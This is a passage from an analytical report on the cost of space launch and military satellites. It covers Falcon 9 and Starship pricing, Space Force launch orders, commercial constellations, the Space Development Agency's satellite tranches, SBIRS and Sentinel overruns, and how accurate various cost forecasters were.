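| Cost of revenue per customer launch | $51 million | $34 million | $31 million |
| Launch-services revenue per customer launch | $59 million | $58 million | $60 million |

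The two "per launch" rows are totals divided by the number of launches. The cost of revenue also covers development work for the government and Dragon, the capsule that carries crew and cargo to the International Space Station. The average launch should therefore cost less than $31 million, before research and head-office expenses. The revenue row is probably too low, because SpaceX books some customer launches, such as Dragon missions, under a separate heading.

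Some of the fall in cost per launch is not a real saving. As Starlink took a larger share of flights, SpaceX assigned more of its overheads to the satellite business, which moved $99 million out of these accounts in 2024 and $14 million in 2025. It also did less development work in 2024. Analysys Mason's *SpaceX IPO* also finds that the filing leaves questions about the cost structure of launch unresolved. A flight probably costs between $15 million and $31 million, depending on how much of the fixed cost is assigned to it.

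SpaceX reports that its average price per launch was roughly flat in 2025, while reuse was lowering its costs. The company kept the difference and was spending heavily on its next rocket. It launches its own Starlink satellites at cost, but a military that buys launches from SpaceX pays the customer price. A forecast based on the $15 million cost figure will therefore greatly underestimate the military's bill.

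### What the Space Force pays

In July 2026 the Space Force ordered 18 Falcon 9 launches for $1.6 billion (Smith 2026, *SpaceX Books $1.6B in Space Force Task Orders*). That is about $89 million per launch, 20% above the list price. All 18 are due to launch from Vandenberg by the end of 2027, carrying sensing and targeting satellites (Aviation Week 2026, *SpaceX Secures $1.6 Billion To Launch Space-Based Sensing Sats*). If each rocket carried 17.5 tonnes, the price would be about $5,100 a kilogram. This is probably the best available guide to what the military would pay to launch interceptors, since it is a bulk order on a standard rocket.

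The order belongs to Lane 1, the part of the Space Force's launch programme for missions on which it can accept more risk. Seven companies can compete for this work, and in July the Space Force raised the limit on its total value from $5.6 billion to $17 billion, according to Edwards (2026), in *Space Force Raises NSSL Phase 3 Lane 1 Contract Ceiling to $17B*.

The most valuable satellites and the most difficult orbits fall under Lane 2, where launches cost much more. In April 2025 the Space Force awarded $13.5 billion in contracts to SpaceX, United Launch Alliance and Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company (Albon (2025), in *Space Force issues $13.5 billion in contracts to 3 launch firms*). It expected the contracts to cover about 54 missions, at an average of about $250 million each. SpaceX received $5.9 billion for 28 of them, or about $210 million each.

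United Launch Alliance's average of $225 million in 2014 is about $317 million in 2026 dollars. Compared with that average, the price of a demanding military launch has fallen by about a fifth across the three companies and by about a third at SpaceX, while the prices per kilogram in the table fell by more than 80%. The comparison with 2014 somewhat understates the fall in military prices, since the 2014 average included easier missions that would now go to Lane 1.

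Military launches cost more partly because the Space Force reviews hardware and engineering data in greater depth than most commercial customers do. Many of its satellites also go to high orbits that need a larger rocket or leave too little fuel to recover the booster. FPRI cites reports from 2020 that Air Force launches on Falcon 9 cost about 50% more than civilian ones, presumably because of the security around sensitive payloads. The July order suggests that this premium is smaller when the military buys in bulk.

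The Space Force also pays to keep more than one supplier in business. Having a second supplier was useful in October 2026, when the Space Force moved six launches to SpaceX because United Launch Alliance's new rocket, Vulcan, was grounded (SatNews' *Space Force Reassigns Six National Security Launches to SpaceX Amid Vulcan Grounding* (2026)). But SpaceX has little reason to lower its prices while its main rival can't fly.

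CBO estimated a larger saving than any of these. In 2025 it found that launch costs for constellations like the interceptors' had fallen by 90% since the early 2000s, which would make launch a minor part of an interceptor layer's cost. A 90% fall implies about $2,300 a kilogram, less than half the July order's cost per kilogram even if every rocket is full.

### How accurate were SpaceX's own forecasts?

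SpaceX has been much better at forecasting Falcon 9's price than Starship's schedule. The scores below allow for inflation.

| Forecast | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2004: eventually $500 a pound or less | List price of $4,200 a kilogram; reported company cost of $910 | 2.2 on price, 0.5 on cost |
| 2005: Falcon 9 for $27–35 million | $49.9–56 million when it first flew in 2010 | About 1.5 |
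| 2016: reuse could cut prices by 30% | List price 14% lower in 2026 | 1.2 |
| 2019: Starship in orbit within six months | First orbital flight in September 2026 | Six and a half years late |
| 2022: Starship flights for under $10 million in two to three years | Full reuse not yet achieved by the deadline | Date missed, cost untested |
| June 2026: Starship payloads in orbit by the end of the year | First payloads in September 2026 | On time |

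The forecast Musk made to a Senate committee in 2004 was right if he meant SpaceX's own costs and wrong by a factor of two if he meant the price customers pay. Either result is far better than the Shuttle's score of 12 or 13. Even the 2005 price, which SpaceX announced before it had put anything in orbit, was off by only about half.

Starship is a much larger rocket, designed so that both stages can be reused. The current version should carry 100 tonnes. SpaceX believes Starship can eventually cut the cost of reaching orbit by at least 99%, from a historical average of $18,500 a kilogram to $185 or less, but has set no date. The Next Web's *SpaceX has spent more than $15 billion on Starship* gives a more ambitious target of $10 to $100 a kilogram, which assumes that a vehicle costing $90 million will fly 100 times.

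The cost per kilogram depends mostly on that assumption. Over 100 flights with full loads, the vehicle costs $9 for each kilogram launched. Over ten flights it costs $90, which is almost the top of the target range before SpaceX has paid for propellant, staff or repairs. If the vehicle flies only once, it costs $900. Recovering the $15 billion spent on development would add $150 a kilogram even if SpaceX spread it over 1,000 full flights. Spending is still rising. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that research and development spending in the Space division reached $1.08 billion in the second quarter of 2026.

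SpaceX has acknowledged that it could launch its next Starlink satellites without full reuse. But in a note quoted in *Starship's path to reusability looks murky after SpaceX's S-1* (2026), the satellite market analyst Tim Farrar warns that a launch might then cost as much as $100 million, or $1,000 a kilogram with a full load. That cost per kilogram is slightly higher than Falcon 9's reported internal cost. For SpaceX, then, nearly all of Starship's promised saving depends on reusing the upper stage. New Space Economy also points out that Musk's figures for Starship refer to the company's cost, not to what customers would pay.

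Starship's recent test flights show progress towards a working rocket. The thirteenth, a suborbital flight in July 2026, carried 20 of SpaceX's new, larger Starlink satellites (Moon, 2026, *SpaceX's 13th Starship flight test launches with Starlink's next-gen satellites*). The fourteenth, on 28 September, reached orbit and deployed working satellites for the first time (Boyle, 2026, *SpaceX's Starship Rocket Does Its Job During First Orbital Flight*). One engine on each stage shut down early, and SpaceX shortened the mission to nearly two orbits.

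The fifteenth flight, in November, was a much longer test. *SpaceX launches Starship on 22-hour Flight 15 test* reports that SpaceX called off the attempt to catch the booster with the launch tower's mechanical arms. The booster came down in the Gulf of Mexico instead, so SpaceX did not recover both stages as planned. The flight launched 26 Starlink satellites, according to EconoTimes' *Starship Reaches Orbit as Super Heavy Splashes Down in the Gulf* (2026). SpaceX expects each Starship to carry up to 60 of the new model.

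SpaceX will probably reuse the whole Starship vehicle eventually, since it has caught and reused boosters after earlier tests, and its Falcon 9 landings became routine only after many failures. Its target dates are much less reliable, and no one knows what outside customers will pay.

### A learning curve or a series of steps?

The largest fall in price came with the first Falcon 9, before SpaceX had any production run to learn from, so a learning curve cannot explain it.

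Since then, the list price per launch has changed little. In 2026 dollars it was $76–86 million in 2010, $86 million in 2016 and $74 million in 2026. Falcon 9 flew about 620 times over that period, which is more than nine doublings of its cumulative flights, so the progress ratio for the price per launch is about 99%. The ratio for the price per kilogram is about 94%, and most of that improvement came from redesigns that let the rocket carry more.

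NASA's revised fixed-price estimate for each of Falcon 9's two test rockets was $72 million, or $110 million in 2026 dollars. By 2024, after roughly 360 flights, the reported cost of a launch was $16 million, also in 2026 dollars. This gives a progress ratio of about 80%, meaning that cost fell by about 20% with each doubling of the number of flights. Wright found the same ratio for aircraft in the 1930s, and an advocate of mass production could present the match as proof that rockets follow the classic learning curve.

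The match would be misleading even if the starting point weren't a model's estimate. In 2025 only eight of the 165 Falcon 9 launches used a new booster. SpaceX cut the cost of a flight by building far fewer boosters per launch, which isn't the kind of saving Wright measured. Experience still mattered, because engineers had to learn from returned boosters how many times they could safely fly one. SpaceX may also have become much better at making upper stages, since it needs a new one for every launch, but it doesn't publish what they cost.

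Orbiting interceptors could not save money through reuse, because nobody recovers them. Their makers would have to cut manufacturing costs instead.

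## Did building satellites in large numbers make them cheap for the military?

Satellites are the mass-produced hardware most similar to orbiting interceptors, and neither is reused. Commercial companies tried mass-producing satellites first, and the US military began copying their approach in 2019.

### Four commercial constellations

| Constellation and year of plan | Planned cost | Outcome | Satellites launched | Fate |
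|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iridium, 1990 | Over $2 billion for a system of 77 satellites | About $5 billion for a system of 66; a reported $5 million to make each satellite | 95, with spares | Bankrupt in 1999, later revived |
| Teledesic, 1994 | $9 billion for a system of 840 | Unit price untested | 1, for testing | Work stopped in 2002 |
| OneWeb, 2015 | Under $500,000 a satellite | About $1 million a satellite | About 650 | Bankrupt in 2020, then rescued |
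| Starlink, 2015 | $10–15 billion for a system of about 4,000 | An estimated $250,000 for an early satellite and $800,000 for a later, larger one | Over 10,000 | In service |

Motorola designed Iridium to let people make phone calls from anywhere on Earth. Motorola borrowed methods from electronics and car factories, and at its peak the production line finished a satellite about every five days. The manufacturing worked, but too few customers wanted a bulky phone with expensive calls, and Iridium went bankrupt nine months after starting service. New owners bought the network for about $25 million. By the time they ordered replacement satellites in 2010, the original production line had long since shut down, so they paid another manufacturer $2.1 billion for 81 satellites, or about $26 million each.

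Teledesic, an internet venture backed by Bill Gates, never set up a production line. By 1997 it had cut its plan from 840 satellites to 288 larger ones but kept the $9 billion budget, which raised the planned system cost per satellite from $11 million to $31 million.

OneWeb's satellites cost $1 million each, twice the company's target but still a remarkably low price for a working 150-kilogram satellite. The company ran out of money before finishing the constellation and went bankrupt. The British government and the Indian company Bharti then bought it and completed the network.

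The Starlink figures are the least reliable in the table because they are outside analysts' estimates. SpaceX executives have said only that the early satellites cost well under $1 million. If the estimates are right, an early Starlink satellite cost about $1,000 a kilogram, compared with nearly $7,000 for OneWeb's. The later model costs about the same per kilogram, so making thousands more does not seem to have lowered that figure much. But the later satellite carries about four times as much data for roughly three times the cost, so each unit of capacity costs about 20% less.

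SpaceX also operates the satellites it makes, so unlike a military buyer, it doesn't pay a supplier's profit and can change a design without renegotiating a contract.

### The old military pattern

The Air Force used to buy a few very capable satellites and expect them to last for more than a decade. Its Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS) detects the heat of missile launches, mostly from geosynchronous orbit, where a satellite 36,000 kilometres up stays above the same part of the Earth. The system has six satellites of its own and sensors on four others, according to The Cipher Brief's *Inside the $35 Billion Plan to Track Hypersonic Missiles from Space*.

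GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2021) reports that the cost of the Space Based Infrared System (SBIRS) grew from $5.6 billion in 1996 to $20.3 billion in 2020, 3.6 times as much. The first satellite was launched in 2011, nine years late. The Air Force had started with immature technology and unclear requirements, underestimated the software work, and supervised the programme badly, and funding was unstable. The ground system could not make full use of the satellites' sensors until 2019. SBIRS is an extreme case, with the largest cost growth of any space programme in an earlier GAO list reproduced in SpacePolicyOnline's *GAO Details Cost Growth in DOD Space Programs*.

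Part of the increase came from buying more satellites. The Pentagon added the fifth and sixth to the approved programme in 2012, and leaving them out lowers the score to about 3. Those two also did much better on cost than the rest. The Department of Defense's *Space Based Infrared System High (SBIRS High)* (2019) puts their cost at $3.25 billion, 16% below the approved estimate, and reports that buying them together saved 37% compared with an early estimate for buying them separately.

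Forecasting is much easier for the fifth copy of a satellite than for the first. But a year after awarding the contract, the Air Force switched the pair to a modernised spacecraft body, which required new flight software. Each satellite still cost $1.6 billion.

### The Space Development Agency

The Pentagon set up the Space Development Agency (SDA) in March 2019 to change how it bought satellites. Its first director, Fred Kennedy, wanted to copy the smartphone industry and buy "commodities" that the military could soon replace, according to C4ISRNet's *Space agency has an ambitious plan to launch ‘hundreds’ of small satellites*. SDA would buy a new batch, or tranche, every two years. Transport satellites would relay data between forces around the world, and tracking satellites would use infrared sensors to follow missiles in flight.

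In January 2020 Kennedy's successor, Derek Tournear, told reporters that the satellites would weigh a few hundred kilograms, last five years and cost "in the 10-ish million dollars" each (Harper, *Space Development Agency Rolling Out Solicitations*, 2020). He wanted companies to build one satellite of each type a week. Defense One's *Pentagon Wants to Build One Satellite Per Week* (2020) reports that he also promised full global coverage in fiscal 2026.

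The prices below are contract values divided by the number of satellites. They include the makers' ground equipment and software but not launch. The last column adjusts them for consumer inflation since the award.

| Type and tranche | Awarded | Satellites | Price each | In July 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport, Tranche 0 | 2020 | 20 | $14.1 million | $18.1 million |
| Transport, Tranche 1 | 2022 | 126 | $14.1 million | $16.6 million |
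| Transport, Tranche 2 Alpha | 2023 | 100 | $13.3 million | $14.4 million |
| Transport, Tranche 2 Beta | 2023 | 90 | $22.9 million | $24.9 million |
| Transport, Tranche 2 Gamma | 2024 | 10 | $17.0 million | $18.0 million |
| Tracking, Tranche 0 | 2020 | 8 | $43 million | $55 million |
| Tracking, Tranche 1 | 2022 | 28 | $47 million | $53 million |
| Tracking, Tranche 2 | 2024 | 54 | $47 million | $51 million |
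| Tracking, Tranche 3 | 2025 | 72 | $49 million | $50 million |

The first two transport contracts come from Defense Daily (2022). The first tracking contracts come from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *military satellites*, and the second tracking contracts from eoPortal's *SDA (Space Development Agency)*. The later transport prices and the Tranche 3 price come from totals in GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026).

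The bids for the first transport satellites came in at about $14 million each, 1.4 times the $10 million target. Tournear later gave the Defense Writers Group (2022) a comparison more favorable to SDA. He said that when SDA first proposed the satellites, people in the Pentagon said they would cost $100–200 million each, while SDA estimated $15–25 million. By those figures, SDA's estimate was slightly too high, and its critics' estimates were too high by a factor of seven to fourteen. NASA's first estimates of the cost of Falcon 9 had been wrong by a similar factor.

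Tournear was much less accurate about later prices. In September 2021 he expected the $14.1 million price to "continue to go down", U.S. Indo-Pacific Command reports. Two years later he said Tranche 2 would convince the Pentagon that it could keep paying about $15 million "in perpetuity", according to York Space Systems' *Space Development Agency awards York Space $615 million contract for 62 satellites* (2023). Tranche 2 transport satellites cost an average of $17.8 million each.

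The average price rose mainly because of the Beta satellites, which carry more complex radios. The simpler Alpha satellites averaged $14.4 million each, down from $16.6 million in Tranche 1 (both in 2026 dollars), because York, the cheapest maker, built 62% of them, compared with a third of the Tranche 1 transport satellites. York's own price was $10.7 million in Tranche 1 and $10.8 million for the Alphas, even though it was building more satellites. Northrop Grumman's price rose from about $19 million to $20 million.

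The price of tracking satellites has fallen by about 9% since Tranche 0, after inflation. Over the same period, cumulative orders rose from eight satellites to 162, which is more than four doublings. The progress ratio is therefore about 98%, meaning that the price fell by only about 2% with each doubling. Because the makers and designs changed over that period, the ratio shows how SDA's prices changed as its orders grew, but is weak evidence of how fast any one factory learned. GAO found no discernible trend in prices up to Tranche 2, although SDA had expected larger orders to make that tranche's tracking satellites cheaper.

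### Why the satellites cost more than commercial ones

SpaceX built four of the first eight tracking satellites. When it won the contract in 2020, it was already mass-producing Starlinks for well under $1 million each, yet it charged SDA $37 million per satellite. Its competitor L3Harris charged $48 million, so experience with Starlink may have helped. But most of SpaceX's price evidently paid for things other than the parts it was mass-producing.

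The infrared sensor is probably the largest extra cost. A Tranche 1 tracking satellite cost $33 million more than a transport satellite, though both need a spacecraft body, power and laser links. The sensor's detector is a wafer that has to stay perfectly flat, and GAO reports that large ones are slow and difficult to make. Each satellite also needs software that can pick out a dim missile against a fast-moving background. Commercial internet satellites need neither the sensor nor the software, so there is no existing mass market to lower the price.

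Laser links should be a smaller difference, because SpaceX puts them on Starlink satellites too. But SpaceX only has to connect satellites of its own design, while SDA has to connect satellites from competing manufacturers. All five groups of Tranche 1 satellites used different laser suppliers, and none of those suppliers had yet made a link in orbit. By July 2025, only two of the four Tranche 0 makers had shown that their satellites could connect with each other in space, and both had bought their lasers from the same subcontractor.

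Security adds work that commercial operators can avoid. General Dynamics, which runs the ground system, had planned to reuse a large amount of existing software, but it did not meet the Pentagon's cybersecurity rules. The company's estimate of the cost of this part of the job rose from $743,000 to $6.8 million by June 2024. Secure networking also makes the satellites more complicated, since they have to connect to military radios and keep working if they lose contact with the ground.

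Buying from several makers also raises SDA's costs. It divided the 126 Tranche 1 transport satellites equally between three companies, so each made only 42. On a 90% learning curve, three runs of 42 cost 18% more than one run of 126. The difference between the companies' prices added more to the total. York charged $9.1 million a satellite, while Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman charged nearly $17 million. If York had built all 126 at its price, SDA would have paid $1.15 billion instead of $1.77 billion.

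SDA had reasons not to give York the whole order. York was a small company that might not have managed three times the work, and a single supplier could raise its price later. The Pentagon's cost office warned SDA that prices would rise if it did not choose one vendor and stay with it. Tournear replied that relying on single suppliers had driven up costs in the past. Both arguments have some support. Competition brought in York, whose price was 45% lower than Lockheed's, but SDA then gave two-thirds of the order to more expensive companies.

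Finally, SDA keeps changing the satellites. In Tranche 0, some could connect to Link 16, the data network that NATO aircraft and ships use, while others had more laser links. Every Tranche 1 satellite had both, which made it 15–20% heavier. Tranche 2 had three versions of the transport satellite, and *SDA taps York for 62 Tranche 2 Transport Layer data relay sats* (Breaking Defense, 2023) reports that SDA moved 24 satellites from one version to another during contract negotiations. The Pentagon's cost office concluded in 2023 that continuous development would reset the learning curve with each tranche.

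Tournear argued that the savings had gone into better satellites. This is a fair point about Tranche 1, whose price per kilogram was at least 20% lower than Tranche 0's after inflation. But a buyer who wants the cheapest possible satellite has to stop improving it, and SDA's purpose was to add new capabilities every two years.

Very small orders cost even more per satellite. SDA paid $414 million for eight satellites designed to guide weapons to their targets, according to Munoz's *SDA developing FOO Fighter counter-hypersonic programme*. At $52 million each, they cost slightly more than tracking satellites from a batch of 72.

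### What the makers spend

SDA buys the satellites at fixed prices, so the makers bear most of the risk of overruns and may be selling below cost. Tournear said in 2023 that some people thought companies were "losing their shirt" on SDA's contracts, though he did not believe it.

GAO found that the Pentagon lacks the data to tell who is right. The Tranche 1 and 2 satellite makers have to report their costs only when they win the contract, when they complete the design, and after their second launch. Their suppliers do not have to report at all. Because Tranche 1 launched late, SDA had to choose the makers of the Tranche 3 tracking satellites before it had the final cost reports. The Pentagon's cost office said the prices of the Tranche 0 and 1 contracts had grown, but it could not explain why without better data.

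Some companies' behaviour suggests that the prices may be too low for them. Raytheon won a contract for seven tracking satellites in February 2023 and asked to end it later that year, because it had greatly underestimated the software. One contractor told GAO that it would not bid again because it could not reuse enough of its designs to make the profit it wanted. Another said it would have given up if it had not won a Tranche 2 contract. But other firms kept bidding, and SDA had no difficulty awarding four contracts for Tranche 3, so the prices are not obviously too low for everyone. York's price stayed stable over three tranches, which suggests that York, at least, is comfortable with it.

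For the ground system, the government bears the risk instead, because the contract reimburses General Dynamics for its costs. The estimate for the Tranche 1 work grew from $325 million in 2022 to nearly $445 million in 2024, partly because SDA expected the company to integrate the whole system but had not clearly said so. By May 2025, the Pentagon's contract managers expected the ground work for Tranches 1 and 2 to cost more than $1 billion.

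The total cost is even less certain. The Pentagon has committed nearly $11 billion to SDA's constellation since 2020 and plans to spend nearly $35 billion through fiscal 2029. SDA does not keep its own cost estimate for the programme, although Air Force rules require one. In 2023 the Pentagon's cost office estimated that the satellites and ground system would cost at least $112.5 billion through 2040. The office also began a separate estimate for SDA's constellation alone, but abandoned it because it would not be ready in time for the decision it was meant to inform.

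GAO recommended that SDA build a reliable cost estimate from actual cost data, starting with Tranche 3, and the Pentagon agreed. When SDA sought bids for Tranche 3 tracking satellites, it asked for annual cost reports, including from larger subcontractors.

### Faster, but late

SDA's best argument is speed. SBIRS took 15 years from the start of the programme to its first satellite launch, and GAO found that the average major weapon programme takes about 12 years to deliver. SDA launched its first Tranche 0 satellites about two and a half years after ordering them, and its first Tranche 1 satellites after about three and a half years. In 2023 it awarded contracts only three or four months after asking for bids. By the end of 2025 it had 42 Tranche 1 transport satellites in orbit (Space Development Agency, 2026).

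That document also says SDA is on pace to deliver its first transport service on the "originally advertised schedule". This is hard to square with what Tournear advertised in 2020:

| Milestone | Original date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Tranche 0 in place | End of fiscal 2022 | Launched between April 2023 and February 2024 |
| First Tranche 1 transport launch | September 2024 | September 2025 |
| First Tranche 1 tracking launch | April 2025 | Expected in May 2026, as of January 2026 |
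| Regional service from Tranche 1 | 2024 | Expected from 2027 |
| Full global coverage | Fiscal 2026 | Depends on later tranches |

The Space Development Agency (SDA) blamed delays in the supply chain. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) also found that SDA had overestimated how much of its technology was ready. Several makers had planned to use existing commercial spacecraft, which then needed substantial changes, and one maker's flight software had been tested only in a laboratory when the work began. SDA kept awarding new tranches every two years, before it knew whether the previous ones worked.

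Launching a satellite early is also less useful if it can't yet do its job. Some Tranche 0 tracking satellites launched without the software to process missile data on board, and SDA did not load it onto the first of them until March 2025, when that satellite had been in orbit for nearly two years. The first Tranche 1 satellites will have been in orbit for about 16 months by the start of 2027. If they last only the planned five years, that wait will use up more than a quarter of their lives and raise the cost of each useful year by about a third.

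Resilience is a stronger argument for the new approach. An enemy could cripple missile warning by destroying a handful of expensive satellites whose positions are easy to predict, while destroying one satellite out of 72 would do much less damage. Because SDA buys satellites regularly, another tranche is already in production if one performs badly, and its common communication standard lets a new company compete without having built the earlier satellites. Low satellites may also be better at following hypersonic missiles, because these are dimmer than ballistic missiles at launch and can change course.

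### Paying for the same constellation four times

Satellites in low orbit cost much less than SBIRS satellites, but the military needs more of them and has to replace them more often. GAO quotes CBO's finding that four satellites in geosynchronous orbit can cover about as much of the Earth as 72 in low orbit. This makes a rough comparison possible, using the last two SBIRS satellites and the Tranche 3 tracking satellites:

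| In 2026 dollars | SBIRS | SDA tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Price of one satellite | $2.4 billion | $50 million |
| Satellites for comparable coverage | 4 | 72 |
| Price of the full set | $9.8 billion | $3.6 billion |
| Launch | $1.0 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Planned life | 12 years | 5 years |
| Cost per year of coverage | $0.9 billion | $0.9 billion |

The launch figures use the military's recent average prices: $250 million for a demanding launch to a high orbit and $89 million for a Falcon 9 carrying seven tracking satellites. The price of one satellite has fallen by 98%, but a year of coverage still costs about the same.

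The comparison leaves out ground systems and the transport satellites that SDA's tracking satellites depend on, so it may understate the newer system's cost. It may also understate the cost of SBIRS, because most of the development was already paid for by the time the Air Force ordered the last two satellites. Even with equal coverage, the new satellites should track missiles that SBIRS cannot follow well, and they are harder to destroy as a group. SDA has probably bought a more useful system for similar money.

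The cost of replacement is easy to calculate:

satellites bought = satellites in orbit × years of service ÷ life of each satellite

Tournear expected SDA's constellation to settle at about 500 satellites, 400 for transport and 100 for tracking. At the most recent prices, a full set would cost $12 billion. Launching it, with 21 transport or seven tracking satellites on each rocket, would take about 33 launches and add another $3 billion. The cost of 20 years of service then depends on how long the satellites last:

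| Life of each satellite | Satellites bought over 20 years | Cost, including launch |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 2,500 | $75 billion |
| 5 years | 2,000 | $60 billion |
| 7 years | 1,430 | $43 billion |
| 10 years | 1,000 | $30 billion |

A budget for only the first set of satellites would include $15 billion, a quarter of the 20-year cost if satellites last as long as planned. Even the $60 billion total leaves out the ground system, staff and developing new versions, which helps explain why the Pentagon's estimate is so much higher. GAO calls replacement a "must-pay" bill because missile warning would develop gaps if Congress skipped a tranche. Tournear objected to forecasting the replacement cost at all, arguing that nobody could say in 2023 what the military would need two decades later. He was right that future designs were unknown, but the number of satellites to replace is fairly predictable.

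Mass production would cut the bill by less than one might expect. If the makers kept the design fixed and followed an unbroken 90% learning curve, four sets of satellites would cost 3.2 times as much as the first set instead of four times, a saving of 19%. An 85% curve would save 28%. Making each satellite last ten years would save 50% if it cost no more to build.

Longer-lived satellites would cost more, because they need extra fuel, spare parts on board and better protection from radiation. But if they lasted twice as long, the military could pay up to twice as much for each one and still save money, since it would need half as many launches. Unlike interceptors in much lower orbits, SDA's tracking satellites orbit at about 1,000 kilometres, where the air is too thin to bring them down within five years. Iridium's first satellites, which orbited at 780 kilometres, were designed to last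 between five and eight years but often worked for nearly 20. If SDA's satellites last half as long as that, the agency could replace them less often, though it would wait longer for the new technology that frequent replacement was supposed to provide.

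## Are these cases typical, and whose estimates came closest?

The Space Shuttle and SBIRS are well known partly because they missed their estimates so badly, so they are a poor guide to how wrong an ordinary estimate is.

### How far do ordinary weapon programmes overrun?

RAND's *Historical Cost Growth of Completed Weapon System Programs* found a systematic bias towards underestimating the cost of new weapons, and a lot of uncertainty about the final cost of any one of them. The study looked at programmes completed over about 30 years. On average they cost 46% more than the Pentagon had estimated when it approved full development (a score of 1.46), according to the summary in DefenceTalk's *Is Weapon System Cost Growth Increasing?* (2007).

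The follow-up study, *Is Weapon System Cost Growth Increasing?* (Younossi, Arena and colleagues, 2007), examined whether estimates had improved. Many of the newer programmes were unfinished, so the team compared development costs five years after approval. It found no significant difference from one decade to the next, despite many attempts at reform.

McNicol (2018), in *Acquisition Policy, Cost Growth, and Cancellations of Major Defense Acquisition Programs*, examined a sample of 45 programmes that the Pentagon approved between 1987 and 2002. The cost per item, including development, grew by an average of 37% over the approved baseline in constant dollars, and in twelve programmes it grew by more than 50%. If the Pentagon bought more or fewer items than planned, McNicol used a learning curve to estimate what the planned number would have cost. He works for the Institute for Defense Analyses,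 a non-profit that advises the Pentagon.

Kim, Axelband and colleagues (2015), in *Acquisition of Space Systems*, report that by the five-year measure, satellite costs grew more than those of any other kind of weapon system. Of the five large satellite programmes they studied in detail, SBIRS and three others had major cost growth. The fifth, GPS III, had moderate growth but was still in development. Leonard and Wallace (2014), in the RAND report *Air Force Major Defense Acquisition Program Cost Growth Is Driven by Three...*, name the F-35A fighter and three satellite and launch projects as the main sources of the Air Force's cost growth. Cost growth was therefore common in satellite programmes, and SBIRS was an extreme case.

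These averages probably make early forecasts look more accurate than they were. They leave out cancelled programmes, and they start from the estimate at approval, which can come years after an advocate first names a price.

### Legal limits and the Sentinel missile

Under the Nunn–McCurdy law, if a programme's unit cost rises 25% above its current baseline or 50% above its original one, the Pentagon has to cancel it or certify that it is essential and that no cheaper alternative exists. A Department of Defense report lists seven programmes over one of these limits at the end of 2006. The Pentagon had already terminated one of them, an electronics system for infantry called Land Warrior. SBIRS exceeded the limits four times, and the Pentagon kept it each time.

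The largest current case is Sentinel, the missile that will replace the Air Force's land-based nuclear missiles. In 2020 the Air Force expected to pay about $78 billion for 659 missiles and the facilities to launch them, or $118 million per missile. By July 2024 the estimate for the same number of missiles was $141 billion, or $214 million each. The score so far is 1.8. The Pentagon certified the programme anyway, and the Air Force now expects the first missiles to enter service in the early 2030s instead of 2029.

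Most of the early increase came from silos and command systems. The Air Force had planned to refurbish 450 existing silos, but in 2025 it said it would need new ones. Cheaper missiles would have done little to prevent this overrun.

Sentinel also shows how much a single programme can affect the total. According to AllMind's summary of GAO's 2025 assessment, the estimated cost of the Pentagon's major programmes had grown by $49.3 billion, largely because of Sentinel, though GAO also cited inflation and delays. The increase was only about 2% of the $2.4 trillion the Pentagon plans to spend on its costliest weapons, a total given in GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026).

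Programmes may be further behind than their schedules show. GAO found that some programmes had postponed important intermediate steps without changing their delivery dates, so it expects the average delivery time, already more than 12 years, to rise further.

### An overrun is not the same as a failed cost collapse

Costs ordinarily grow by tens of percent, and a doubling is a bad result. In forecasts of a cost collapse, new hardware costs a tenth as much as the old, or less. With the average overrun of 46%, hardware forecast to cost a tenth as much as the old would still cost only about 15% as much, so the average overrun alone is not enough to refute such a forecast.

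But the average comes mostly from estimates that relied on the cost of earlier systems. A forecaster who expects costs to collapse sets that evidence aside, so the error can be much larger. If the forecast promises a tenfold fall and the new system costs as much as the old one, the forecast scores 10. The Shuttle's promised operating cost scored 13.

It is hard to say how often military hardware has become ten times cheaper, because the RAND and IDA studies compare each system's cost with its own estimate, not with its predecessor's cost. Launch came close to a tenfold drop. Falcon 9's list price per kilogram is nearly eight times lower than the Shuttle's operating cost in 1993, and the price in the Space Force's bulk order is about six times lower. Each of SDA's tracking satellites costs 98% less than each of the last SBIRS satellites, but a year of coverage costs about the same.

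Prices have fallen further for some components. The price of integrated circuits fell by more than 90% during the 1960s, and at first the US military and NASA were almost the only buyers. Small attack drones may be the best example of a cheap complete weapon. Ukrainian workshops build them from hobby parts for a few hundred dollars each. The drones do some of the work of guided anti-tank missiles, which cost far more, but they carry less explosive and are easier to jam.

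Weapons that became ten times cheaper while doing the same job are much harder to find. Mass production alone rarely cuts costs that much. The 523 American military products of the Second World War fell in cost by about 7% with each doubling of output. At that rate, a tenfold fall takes about 32 doublings, or several billion items.

### Who came closest?

The table compares forecasts that have an outcome or, for Sentinel, a later official estimate. As before, a score above 1 means the forecast was too low.

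| Who made the forecast | What they forecast | Score |
|---|---|---|
| NASA, running the programme | Shuttle operating cost per flight | 13 |
| Air Force, running the programme | SBIRS, at the original quantity | about 3 |
| Air Force, running the programme | Sentinel | 1.8 so far |
| SDA, running the programme | First transport satellites | 1.4 |
| OneWeb, the owner | Cost of a satellite | 2 |
| SpaceX, the seller | Falcon 9's first list price | about 1.5 |
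| Hanushek of CBO, independent | Shuttle cost per flight, at the 1993 flight rate | 1.6 |
| Pielke and Byerly, outside critics | Shuttle cost per flight, 1991–2010 | 1.25 |
| NASA's cost analysts, outside the company | Falcon 9 development, before visiting SpaceX | 0.08–0.18 |
| Pentagon sceptics, as Tournear recalled them | SDA's transport satellites | 0.07–0.14 |

The organisations running or selling a system underestimated its cost in every row. There are exceptions elsewhere, such as the Shuttle's development, which cost about 10% less than NASA estimated. Outsiders' estimates were sometimes too low and sometimes too high. NASA underestimated the cost of flying the Shuttle by a factor of about 13 and overestimated the cost of developing Falcon 9 by a factor of up to 13.

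Part of the critics' advantage came from timing. Pielke and Byerly already had eight years of Shuttle costs to work from. Hanushek's score uses the seven flights NASA made in fiscal 1993, which he could not have known in 1985. The lowest flight rate he considered was 12 a year, which gives him a score of 2.3. He was still much closer than NASA, mainly because he recognised how much of the cost was fixed.

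The independent estimators did well when they had data from the same programme or a similarly run one, but badly when a company that worked differently built the hardware.

Pessimistic errors are also harder to observe. If an official overestimates the cost of a weapon and the government doesn't buy it, nobody finds out that the estimate was wrong. The Falcon 9 error was discovered only because SpaceX built the rocket. So the true share of pessimistic errors is probably higher than this table suggests, though there is no good way to measure it.

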